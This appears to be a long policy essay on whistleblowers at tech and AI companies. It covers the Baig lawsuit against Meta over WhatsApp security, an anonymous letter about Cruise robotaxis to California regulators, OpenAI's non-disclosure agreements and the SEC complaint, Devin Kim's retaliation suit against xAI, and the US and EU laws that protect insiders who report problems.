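Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021. He describes himself as its head of security, while the company calls him a software engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer gave Bloomberg emails in which Meta employees referred to him as head of security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

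Soon after he arrived, he and Meta's central security team ran a red-team exercise on the company's defences. By his account, it showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy or steal it without leaving a trace. Frank on Fraud's *WhatsApp Security Chief Says Up To 500,000 Accounts Compromised Daily* (2025) reproduces his court filing, which describes the more than three years of internal escalation that followed.

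Baig raised the problem with his supervisor about five times in a year. Then, in August 2022, he told Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, that the app had ten engineers working on security, while companies of similar size had around 200. Cathcart asked him to put his concerns in writing. Baig's document listed six failures, including that WhatsApp had no full inventory of the data it collected, did not monitor who looked at it, and could not reliably detect a breach. He also estimated that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day.

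Zatko's case was already in the news when Baig presented his findings to about ten executives that October. The global head of public policy asked whether WhatsApp would face the same consequences as "Mudge at Twitter", and Baig then sent everyone present an article about Zatko. If Baig's account is accurate, Zatko's complaint to regulators about Twitter helped Baig show WhatsApp executives the danger. But it did not get him the fixes he wanted. In March 2023 he wrote that he had seen little or no progress and that WhatsApp risked action by the FTC and others.

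Baig was referring to the order under which Facebook, as Meta was then called, paid $5 billion. It took effect in 2020 and also covers WhatsApp. Baig alleged that the order allowed only employees with a documented business need to access personal information. If so, his figure of 1,500 engineers with access would come close to establishing a violation. The FTC could test the claim by demanding the access list and the written justifications. Meta might answer that those engineers needed the data for their work, or that it had other controls, but it would have to produce records to support that.

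In January 2024 Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel, alleging breaches of the order and accusing the central security team of falsifying reports to hide its decisions not to fix known risks. He later alleged that WhatsApp was also reporting too few security incidents to regulators. An agency would struggle to get this kind of information without an insider, because much of a compliance file comes from the company. When Meta opposed the FTC's attempt to change the order, for example, it said it had itself disclosed technical errors in Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. Those errors became part of the FTC's case. According to The Record, the agency accused Meta of deceiving parents about their control over their children's contacts.

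Baig also alleged that Meta blocked security features his team had built, including one that let people recover a hijacked account from their own phone. About 25,000 accounts a day were recovered while the feature was switched on for 5 percent of users, but managers then had it withdrawn. Scaling that up to all users gives 500,000 accounts a day, which is probably how he reached his later, much higher estimate of takeovers. The calculation works only if the 5 percent were typical users and the recovered accounts had really been hijacked.

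A senior engineer told Baig in June 2024 that "this company doesn't do anything for security unless forced by the FTC", according to Frank on Fraud's summary. This is one colleague's remark, relayed by Baig, who was suing the company. Despite the remark, Baig apparently never took the matter to the FTC, which could have enforced the order. CyberScoop and Bloomberg Government describe a report to the SEC in November 2024 and a retaliation complaint in January 2025 to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labour agency that handles such claims, but neither mentions a complaint to the FTC.

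### The lawsuit and Meta's reply

Meta told Baig on 10 February 2025 that it was dismissing him for poor performance, less than two months after he had told Zuckerberg about his report to the SEC. He sued on 8 September, the day Whistleblower Aid announced the six insiders' disclosure about virtual reality. The *New York Times* was the first to report the lawsuit, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*.

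WhatsApp's spokesman Carl Woog said Baig had lost his job for poor work and was now making "distorted claims". The company also argued that OSHA had cleared it of wrongdoing, and gave CyberScoop two letters. In the letter explaining its reasoning, OSHA found no likely link between Baig's reports and his treatment, largely because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. But that letter is dated 13 February, three days after the notice of dismissal and two months before Baig complained to OSHA about being fired, so it can hardly settle why Meta fired him.

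Baig says his supervisor first criticised his performance three days after he circulated the September 2022 document, having praised him three months earlier. That timing supports his claim that the criticism was retaliation. It is harder to tell whether his dismissal was also retaliation, because it came more than two years after the document, following a long dispute. Meta had known since at least May 2023 that he might bring a retaliation claim, because the two sides signed an agreement that month to extend his deadline for filing one.

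No court has decided whether 1,500 engineers had that access. *Meta’s security practice violated US FTC privacy requirements, whistleblower alleges* (Yuan, 2025) focuses on the FTC order, but Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. The Act does not list breaches of FTC orders, so Baig had to present poor data security as a case of misleading investors.

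On 23 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to amend his complaint. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules, and had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* summarised the ruling as also finding that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls. By late October Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. Meta argued that the complaint still did not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about the reports he says the law protected, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

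The ruling means that an FTC order can make a violation easier to prove without protecting the employee who reports it. WhatsApp may still have violated its order.

### What an insider at an AI company could report

The FTC has already issued orders about AI products. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general text. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence.

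Suppose a chatbot company were under the same clause and advertised that its new model almost never encourages delusions. An engineer there knows that the company tested only short conversations, and that the model did badly when a colleague tried hour-long ones. The engineer could send the FTC the advertisement, the date, and the names of both tests. FTC staff could demand the evidence behind the claim and check whether it covered long conversations. A better test the following month would not excuse the company, because it needed the evidence when it made the claim.

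The clause would be much less useful if the company had not advertised such a claim. Even if the model were persuading patients to stop taking their medication every day, the engineer would have no claim to compare with the test results. If the company had made one, it could comply just by deleting the advertisement, as in other deception cases. An order modelled on Rite Aid's would require the company to test the system and shut it down if its errors put people at risk, so the engineer could report the defect itself.

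Even a very expensive order helps an insider only with the subjects it covers. Meta's 2020 order covers personal information. An employee who wanted to report the rules that let Meta's chatbots have romantic conversations with children would have found no obvious breach of the order, and would have had to argue from Section 5, like an insider at a company not under an order.

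## Cruise robotaxis: an anonymous letter to a regulator that issues permits

Self-driving cars are one AI product that regulators can take off the road without first proving a breach of consumer law. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can make a manufacturer repair a dangerous fault through a recall.

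In May 2022, someone who claimed to work for Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors, warned the commission that Cruise was not ready to launch. The commission was about to vote on Cruise's permit. If the power to issue permits makes agencies more responsive to insiders, the effect should be visible in this case.

### The letter

The letter reached the commission's whistleblower inbox on 19 May, according to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022). It mainly claimed that Cruise's driverless cars regularly got stuck in the road, alone or in clusters, which Cruise called a vehicle retrieval event (VRE). Staff could sometimes move the car remotely, but in some cases "fallback systems have also failed" and the car blocked its lane until someone towed it. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched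 Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (2022) quotes a further warning that stranded cars could block emergency vehicles.

The writer also criticized Cruise's process for escalating concerns internally. One documented safety concern had gone unaddressed for six months, when the writer had expected the process to take days. Cruise allegedly hid information about crashes from employees who worked on critical safety systems. According to the letter, employees generally did not think the company was ready but feared admitting it "because of expectations from leadership and investors".

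Cruise replied that 94 percent of respondents in an April survey of its staff had agreed that "Safety is a top priority here". The survey is weak evidence against the letter, because an employee can believe the company cares about safety and still think the cars need another six months. Employees who are afraid to voice doubts may also hide them in a company survey.

Better evidence soon came from internal messages leaked to WIRED. They showed that nearly 60 cars stopped working over a 90-minute period on 28 June after losing contact with a Cruise server, according to SFist (2022). An earlier outage on 18 May, the night before the letter arrived, may have prompted it. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* reports at least four such losses of contact from May onwards. The published extracts of the letter don't mention servers, but a lost connection would explain why staff sometimes could not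 move a car remotely.

### The permit vote

On 2 June the California Public Utilities Commission approved the permit, the first in the state for paid rides without a driver. Its *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) reviews 29 public comments, six of which expressed concern or opposition, but does not mention the letter. A spokesperson later did not say whether the commissioners had known about the letter when they voted.

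They did know that the cars could block traffic. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC’s Application* (2022), dated the day the letter arrived, describes a fire engine heading to a three-alarm fire at 4 a.m. A Cruise car stopped in the only open lane and did not reverse, so the engine waited until a garbage collector ran back and moved his truck. Another Cruise car blocked an intersection for about five minutes beside workers repairing rail signals, who had no way to reach anyone at the company. The city could not tell how often such blockages happened or how well Cruise's backup systems worked, and the letter addressed both questions.

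Even so, the letter would probably not have changed the vote. The commission mainly asked whether the application was complete and the plan for protecting passengers was reasonable. When a taxi drivers' group asked it to wait for more data and investigate various incidents first, it answered that its rules did not make a permit depend on operational thresholds. It considered the safety of the technology the DMV's responsibility. It was also reassured that the service would be small, with up to 30 cars running at night outside the dense downtown core. But it declined to make Cruise seek approval before adding more cars, and by October 2023 Cruise had driverless software in 950 vehicles.

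The commission could at least have asked Cruise how many VREs there had been, since the letter gave the name under which Cruise recorded them. Cruise gave a count at a hearing almost 15 months after the letter. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records 177 unexpected VREs between 1 January and 18 July 2023, 26 of them with a passenger on board. In the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the slide on the number of unexpected stops read "SF doesn't know". Three days after the hearing, the commission let Cruise charge for rides at any hour.

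By Cruise's figures, the fault was becoming rarer, with an average of one VRE per 11,500 miles over the whole period but one per 30,000 miles in June. The letter may have contributed to that, but Cruise was also facing a federal investigation, leaked messages in the press and an angry fire department. It also had a commercial reason to stop sending staff out to fetch cars.

### What the agencies did with the warning

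In July 2022 the commission said it was looking into the letter's concerns. By September it was examining a new set of stalled cars, according to The Washington Times (2022). It has apparently never published a finding about the letter.

NHTSA opened an investigation that December into stalled cars and sudden hard braking. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists Cruise, media reports and San Francisco's transport agencies among its sources on the stalls, and does not mention an insider. The leak to WIRED may have influenced federal investigators more than the letter did, because they could read about it in the news, while the letter went to a state regulator.

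The investigation did not lead to a fix for the stalling. NHTSA closed it in August 2024, and the accompanying recall covered only the braking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that the agency found no crash or injury resulting from the stalls it reviewed. Counting crashes and injuries may understate the danger of stalling, since a car that delays a fire engine can lead to a death without a crash.

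### The accident of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. She suffered severe injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car would usually pull over out of traffic.

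The letter had not warned of this failure, in which a car moved when it should have stayed still. It described cars that stopped and would not move. The affected software dates back to October 2021, seven months before the letter, which suggests that Cruise did not program its cars to pull over because of complaints about blocked streets. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so an employee could easily have worked there for years without seeing the fault.

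Cruise's next actions were closer to the letter's complaint about hidden crash information. The day after the accident, a Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission and said the car had stopped immediately on impact. He left out the dragging, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full recording on 19 October. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

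Fortune (2024) reported that a law firm investigating for Cruise found that staff had shown officials the video but had connectivity problems while doing so. Luu, who published detailed notes on the firm's report, quotes its view that treating a video as a full account was "a fundamentally flawed approach". This doesn't prove that Cruise had hidden crashes from its own engineers in 2022, but officials who had looked into that allegation might have asked harder questions on the phone.

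### Suspension and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, and Cruise's permission to carry passengers automatically lapsed too. Two days later Cruise parked its driverless cars across the country. The DMV could act on its own finding without suing first. By comparison, the FTC sued Rite Aid more than three years after the company had switched off its cameras.

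An agency that issues permits can also influence a company without suspending its permits. In August 2023, after two crashes, one of them with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023).

The commission's ruling cited a maximum fine of $100,000 per offence, with each day a separate offence, so 15 days of silence could have led to a fine of $1.5 million. Cruise settled in 2024 for $112,500. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty through a consent order, Fortune (2024) reported. The company's first two crash reports had omitted the dragging, although Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith, according to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. General Motors had lost nearly $6 billion on the business since the end of 2019, so neither penalty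 can have mattered much compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise had stopped operating by January 2025.

### How a recall works

Federal law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. If the company denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and enforce the order in court. The hard-braking case, which Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) sets out by date, went like this:

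1. Cruise reported three crashes in which its car had braked hard and another road user had run into it from behind. An NHTSA order already required companies to report crashes involving automated cars.
2. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in December 2022. Over the next eleven months Cruise handed over documents and videos, and the agency collected data from five other operators for comparison.
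3. The two sides argued about the results. Cruise presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and that software updates had reduced the problem further.
4. On 17 July 2024 NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall. Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed one on 9 August, specifying the defect, the software versions, the 1,194 cars and the remedy.
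5. A carmaker would normally have to notify owners at this point. Cruise could skip this because it and General Motors owned every car.
6. In September Cruise reported that it had repaired all 1,194. NHTSA had already closed the case, reserving the right to reopen the matter.

"Forces" slightly overstates this, since Cruise had installed the new software by May 2024, before NHTSA asked for the recall. Two recalls in 2023 followed the same pattern. After a Cruise car hit a bus in March 2023, the company updated all 300 affected cars within two days and filed the recall on 3 April, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). When Cruise recalled the software used in the car that dragged the pedestrian, the driverless fleet was already parked, and the company promised to install the fix before those cars drove again. The pressure probably comes earlier, from an open investigation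 that could end in an order.

Recalls still have a large advantage over anything the FTC can do about a faulty chatbot. In a recall, the manufacturer has to describe the defect, say which versions have it, explain what the new software changes and report how many units it has repaired. Microsoft had no such duty when it blocked a few prompts in Copilot Designer. The FTC could impose similar duties through an order, but only after making a case under Section 5 or reaching a settlement.

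Recalls have limits, though. The braking case took almost 20 months, and NHTSA relied partly on Cruise's own data to conclude that the updates worked.

### The price of anonymity

The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the letter, could not verify that its author worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. Automotive News tried to contact the writer and got no reply. An agency that receives an anonymous letter has to consider that a competitor or someone with a grudge may have written it. The agency also cannot easily ask follow-up questions, such as which safety concern had waited six months.

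But the writer had offered to help confirm their identity and employment. The commission could have accepted, kept the name confidential and then asked its questions. A Reddit post of 30 June, apparently by the same person, complained that the commission had not replied. If that is true, its failure to reply did more damage than the writer's anonymity.

Anonymity offered some protection, since Cruise could hardly punish someone it could not identify. Meta, whatever its reason, dismissed Attaullah Baig less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg about his report to the SEC. But the protection was limited. The writer claimed to be a long-time employee and a father, according to GM Authority's *Whistleblower Claims GM’s Cruise Robotaxi Service Wasn’t Ready For Launch* (2022), and Cruise could have searched its records for a safety report that had sat untouched for six months. Details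 that help an agency check a letter also help the employer find its author. An anonymous employee who is found out and fired may struggle to prove that the managers responsible knew about the complaint, which Meta argued Baig had failed to show.

An anonymous insider therefore does best to report things an agency can check without the insider's help. A regulator could check the claim about VREs just by demanding Cruise's own records, but would have needed confidential interviews to test the claim that employees did not believe Cruise was ready. Similarly, someone at a chatbot company could give the FTC the name and date of a failed safety test, provided that more than a handful of colleagues had seen the results.

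## OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements and the legal protection of insiders

The writer of the Cruise letter had nobody to answer questions on their behalf. The OpenAI insiders who complained to the SEC, the securities regulator, in 2024 were also anonymous, but the agency could reach them through their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, who would not disclose whether he represented one person or several. Their complaint was about OpenAI's contracts rather than a faulty model. It alleged that the contracts discouraged staff from telling the government about any wrongdoing.

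### The clauses and the rule against them

Kohn's firm filed a formal complaint and then wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July 2024. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024), the firm wanted the agency to investigate the agreements and any misconduct that employees might have been too intimidated to report. The letter became public on 13 July, after the insiders gave it to Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

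The complainants objected to several clauses. OpenAI's ban on disparaging the company made no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reported that staff allegedly needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities. According to Nicodemus's *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, they also had to tell the company about their communications with regulators and give up any government reward.

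An employee who has to ask the company's permission before talking to a regulator, or report the conversation afterwards, cannot complain in secret. The whistleblower reward is meant to make up for the risk to a career, so giving it up leaves the employee without that compensation.

The complainants relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. If OpenAI's agreements contained the clauses that Kohn described, the complaint was strong, and the SEC would not have needed to show that they had silenced an employee.

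### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made its best-known changes before the complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety there, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he revealed that refusing had put about 85 percent of his family's net worth at risk. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the news site Vox described the agreements on 17 May. They permanently barred former employees from criticising OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

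OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI confirmed this, promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement, and released former employees from the clause unless the clause also bound OpenAI. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements, according to an estimate cited by AIWI, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

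These changes cannot have been a response to the complaint. One employee's refusal and one news story had led OpenAI to make the main concession within a day. The letter to Gensler did not claim credit for the changes. It asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and to review the steps the company was apparently already taking to comply.

The May promises covered criticism and equity, but not the complaint's allegations about obtaining consent, notifying the company and waiving rewards. The clearest later change was a published policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI dates its publication to both April 2024 and October in different passages. October is more likely, because that passage describes the policy being posted on OpenAI's website, with a note that the company had "long had" it.

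If the October date is right, both the complaint and the senators who took it up may have contributed. Five senators wrote to Altman in July. The Office of Senator Schatz asked in its *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) warned in a letter that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. The SEC has announced no action.

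AIWI warned that the new policy's protection against retaliation might be voluntary rather than legally binding. OpenAI also says that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that a company can still punish employees for disclosures it does not prohibit.

Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet, because few engineers will pay a lawyer to find out whether a court would enforce it. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

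### Why insiders take safety problems to a securities regulator

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employer may not punish someone for reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get the job back and receive double the lost pay. The SEC rewards informants with 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to the law firm Debevoise's guide for companies, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An informant can remain anonymous to the SEC at first by reporting through a lawyer, as the OpenAI insiders did.

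Legal protection depends on whom the insider tells. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies mainly to publicly traded companies. Attaullah Baig used that law against Meta.

Legal protection also depends on what the employee reports. A dangerous chatbot is not a securities violation, so the employee must show that the company misled its investors. The OpenAI insiders argued that a company misleads investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. The weakness of this argument, as Wilson and colleagues point out, is that employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have nothing to report, even if its model were equally dangerous. The FTC's power over deception has the same gap.

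The SEC's programme has become less generous too. Debevoise reports that the agency awarded $60 million in its 2025 fiscal year, far less than in earlier years, and has brought fewer cases under Rule 21F-17. Economists have studied whether such rewards bring in better reports.

### No equivalent at the FTC

The FTC Act does not forbid employers to punish employees for reporting a breach of Section 5. The FTC also pays no rewards to whistleblowers, and it has no rule like the SEC's against contracts that keep staff from contacting it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that federal law protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, which mostly exclude AI safety concerns. Federal law does make it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information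 about a federal offence, and the OpenAI complainants cited that provision. But a breach of Section 5 is not a crime, so an ordinary complaint to the FTC would not qualify.

In 2021, Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have banned retaliation against people who report to the FTC and paid them a share of the money the agency collected.

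The ban on retaliation would have helped more people than the rewards. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, so there would usually be no money to share with an informant, even if a letter like Shane Jones's led to an order. Rewards would matter much more at a company already under an order. At the SEC's rates, an informant whose tip led to a penalty like Twitter's $150 million would receive $15 million to $45 million.

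Consumer finance is an exception. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, it also protected employees of banks, lenders and many of their suppliers who report breaches of the laws the bureau enforces. Those laws ban unfair and deceptive practices in much the same terms as Section 5. Employees can report to the CFPB, their employer or any other government authority, including the FTC. The bureau does not pay rewards for these reports.

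Federal law can protect an insider who reports one fault but not an insider who reports a far more dangerous one. If a lender's chatbot falsely tells borrowers that a loan has no late fees, an engineer at the lender who reports this to the FTC has federal protection, but an engineer who reports to the FTC that their company's chatbot tells patients to stop taking their medication does not.

### Trade-secret immunity

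Someone who writes to the FTC can still rely on a few other laws. The broadest is a provision of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

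Immunity matters because the most useful evidence about a model is often secret. Jones quoted one prompt and a public document to the FTC and hardly needed immunity, but an engineer who attached a failed safety test and the training method behind it might need it badly. Wilson and colleagues think the conflict between reporting and trade secrets is often exaggerated, because a finding that a model is dangerous need not reveal how the company built it.

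Because the immunity covers only confidential disclosures, an engineer who sends the test to the FTC and gives a copy to a reporter the same day is immune only for the disclosure to the FTC. The engineer can reduce the risk by giving the documents to the FTC and giving the reporter only an account that omits the secrets, although that account may still breach a confidentiality agreement.

The immunity has other limits. It doesn't excuse opening files the engineer had no right to access. It covers trade-secret claims but doesn't explicitly cancel a confidentiality clause, so the company might still sue for breach of contract. Courts, however, are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported lawbreaking to the government. The immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing the engineer.

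### California's general law and SB 53

An employee who wants protection from retaliation has to turn to state law. Most of the important American AI companies have their main offices in California, where Labor Code section 1102.5 is probably the best protection available to an insider who writes to the FTC. It bars retaliation against employees who give a government agency information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of state or federal law, even if they turn out to be wrong. Section 5 of the FTC Act is a federal law, so a well-founded letter about a deceptive age rating should qualify.

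Section 1102.5 also protects reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employer may not act against someone because it believes the person might report later.

The rules of proof favour employees. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A related provision, section 98.6, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report.

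The main weakness is that the employee must point to a law. Wilson and colleagues found the same problem in the 44 states that forbid dismissals contrary to public policy, where courts have required employees to identify a specific violation. New York also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in Manhattan could therefore report a dangerous model without working out which law it breaks, while one in San Francisco might have to.

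California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people inside the company, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law would probably not have protected Jones, who tested another team's product in his spare time, even if he had worked in California.

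The law also requires the employee to reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 itself or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that talked hundreds of patients out of taking their medication, one conversation at a time, would probably not count. Copilot Designer's pictures and Meta's rules for romantic conversations with children probably wouldn't either. SB 53 therefore adds almost nothing to section 1102.5 for defects like these, which are the kind the FTC could plausibly pursue.

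### The federal bill and Europe's channel

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such protections, note that a similar standard has covered federal employees for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The medication chatbot would have a good chance of meeting the bill's standard. If it did, a letter to the FTC about the chatbot would have federal protection even if its maker had deceived nobody.

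The bill would also stop companies from contractually forcing these disputes into private arbitration, and would offer double back pay. It would not offer rewards comparable to the SEC's.

Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment would cover contractors, which could matter for workers such as those who rate pictures for Microsoft's Copilot. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains protections.

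Passing a law would not make the protection quick. Aviation employees who suffer retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and Wilson and colleagues describe one investigation, into a Boeing employee's complaint, that took nearly four years. They recommend letting employees go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

The European Union already has a dedicated online tool for reporting suspected breaches of its AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened it in November 2025. Insiders can stay anonymous and still receive questions and updates from the office through a secure inbox, whereas the anonymous Cruise writer could not be reached.

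Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches, and in some circumstances those who go public after the authorities fail to act. But it works through EU countries' national laws. An engineer in Dublin or Paris could use it against an American employer. A colleague in California could send the AI Office the same information, but would probably have to rely on Californian law if the company fired them for it.

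### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim helped build the systems that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses to train its Grok chatbot. He joined in April 2024, when the company had about 30 employees, and became head of research tools that December. xAI dismissed him on 15 September 2025. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its new owner, SpaceX, for retaliation. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) sets out his side.

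Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that the company was giving safety too little attention. In January 2025 he warned that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Kim says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, answered such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless", and another time said that AI would kill everyone anyway.

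Kim was also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. xAI blamed bad code. Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had added, instead of correcting the model through training, to counter what Musk saw as political bias. If he is right, this was a shallow fix similar to Microsoft's blocked prompts, except that it made the behaviour worse.

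In August Kim sent a written report on discrimination to xAI's legal department. He later presented his findings to Musk, and gave him an update on Friday 12 September. On Monday evening Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him, days before a planned demonstration to the company's leaders. Kim phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, during the meeting. Hendrycks objected, and later told Kim that Ba kept changing his explanation.

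Much less is known about the company's side. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In October 2026 Kim repeated his account to New York's City Council. A SpaceX government-relations manager said at the same hearing that she did not know about his dismissal, and the council's speaker said afterwards that she did not believe the manager, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. Someone in the manager's job might not know why one engineer left, although the lawsuit had been public for four months.

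There are some reasons for caution about Kim's account. He filed three days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when bad publicity could do the most damage. He had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks founded, so his most important witness is a close colleague. And Ba had apparently tolerated his complaints for nine months, which suggests that safety complaints alone did not get people fired. But Ba acted three days after Kim went over his head to Musk, and embarrassment would explain that timing well, because Musk had questioned in that meeting whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models.

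### Would a letter to the FTC have protected Kim better?

Kim did not go to an agency, and his complaint describes only reports inside xAI, but section 1102.5 protects internal reports too. A law-firm article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a win for Kim could strengthen this protection for safety concerns at Californian companies. xAI also dismissed Kim within 90 days of his latest reports, so section 98.6 could give him the presumption of retaliation.

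He is more likely to have trouble showing that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking the law. He cites a federal law against distributing instructions for explosives, but it generally applies only if the distributor intends the information to be used for a crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A chatbot company will rarely know that about a user. The state provision he cites on bias says that nobody "should" face discrimination in the use of AI, which reads more like a statement of policy than a rule that a company can break.

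Kim has a stronger argument under consumer law. He alleges that xAI misled customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. This resembles a deception claim the FTC could bring, and a judge would find it familiar. But the warnings he describes giving to Ba and the others were about weapons and bias, not advertising. xAI may argue that he thought of the consumer-law theory after it fired him.

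A letter to the FTC would have helped most here. To write a good one, Kim would have had to identify a claim xAI had made about Grok and compare his test results with it. The letter would then have been dated evidence that he believed the company was deceiving people. It would have added no federal protection, so he would still have relied on section 1102.5, as he does now.

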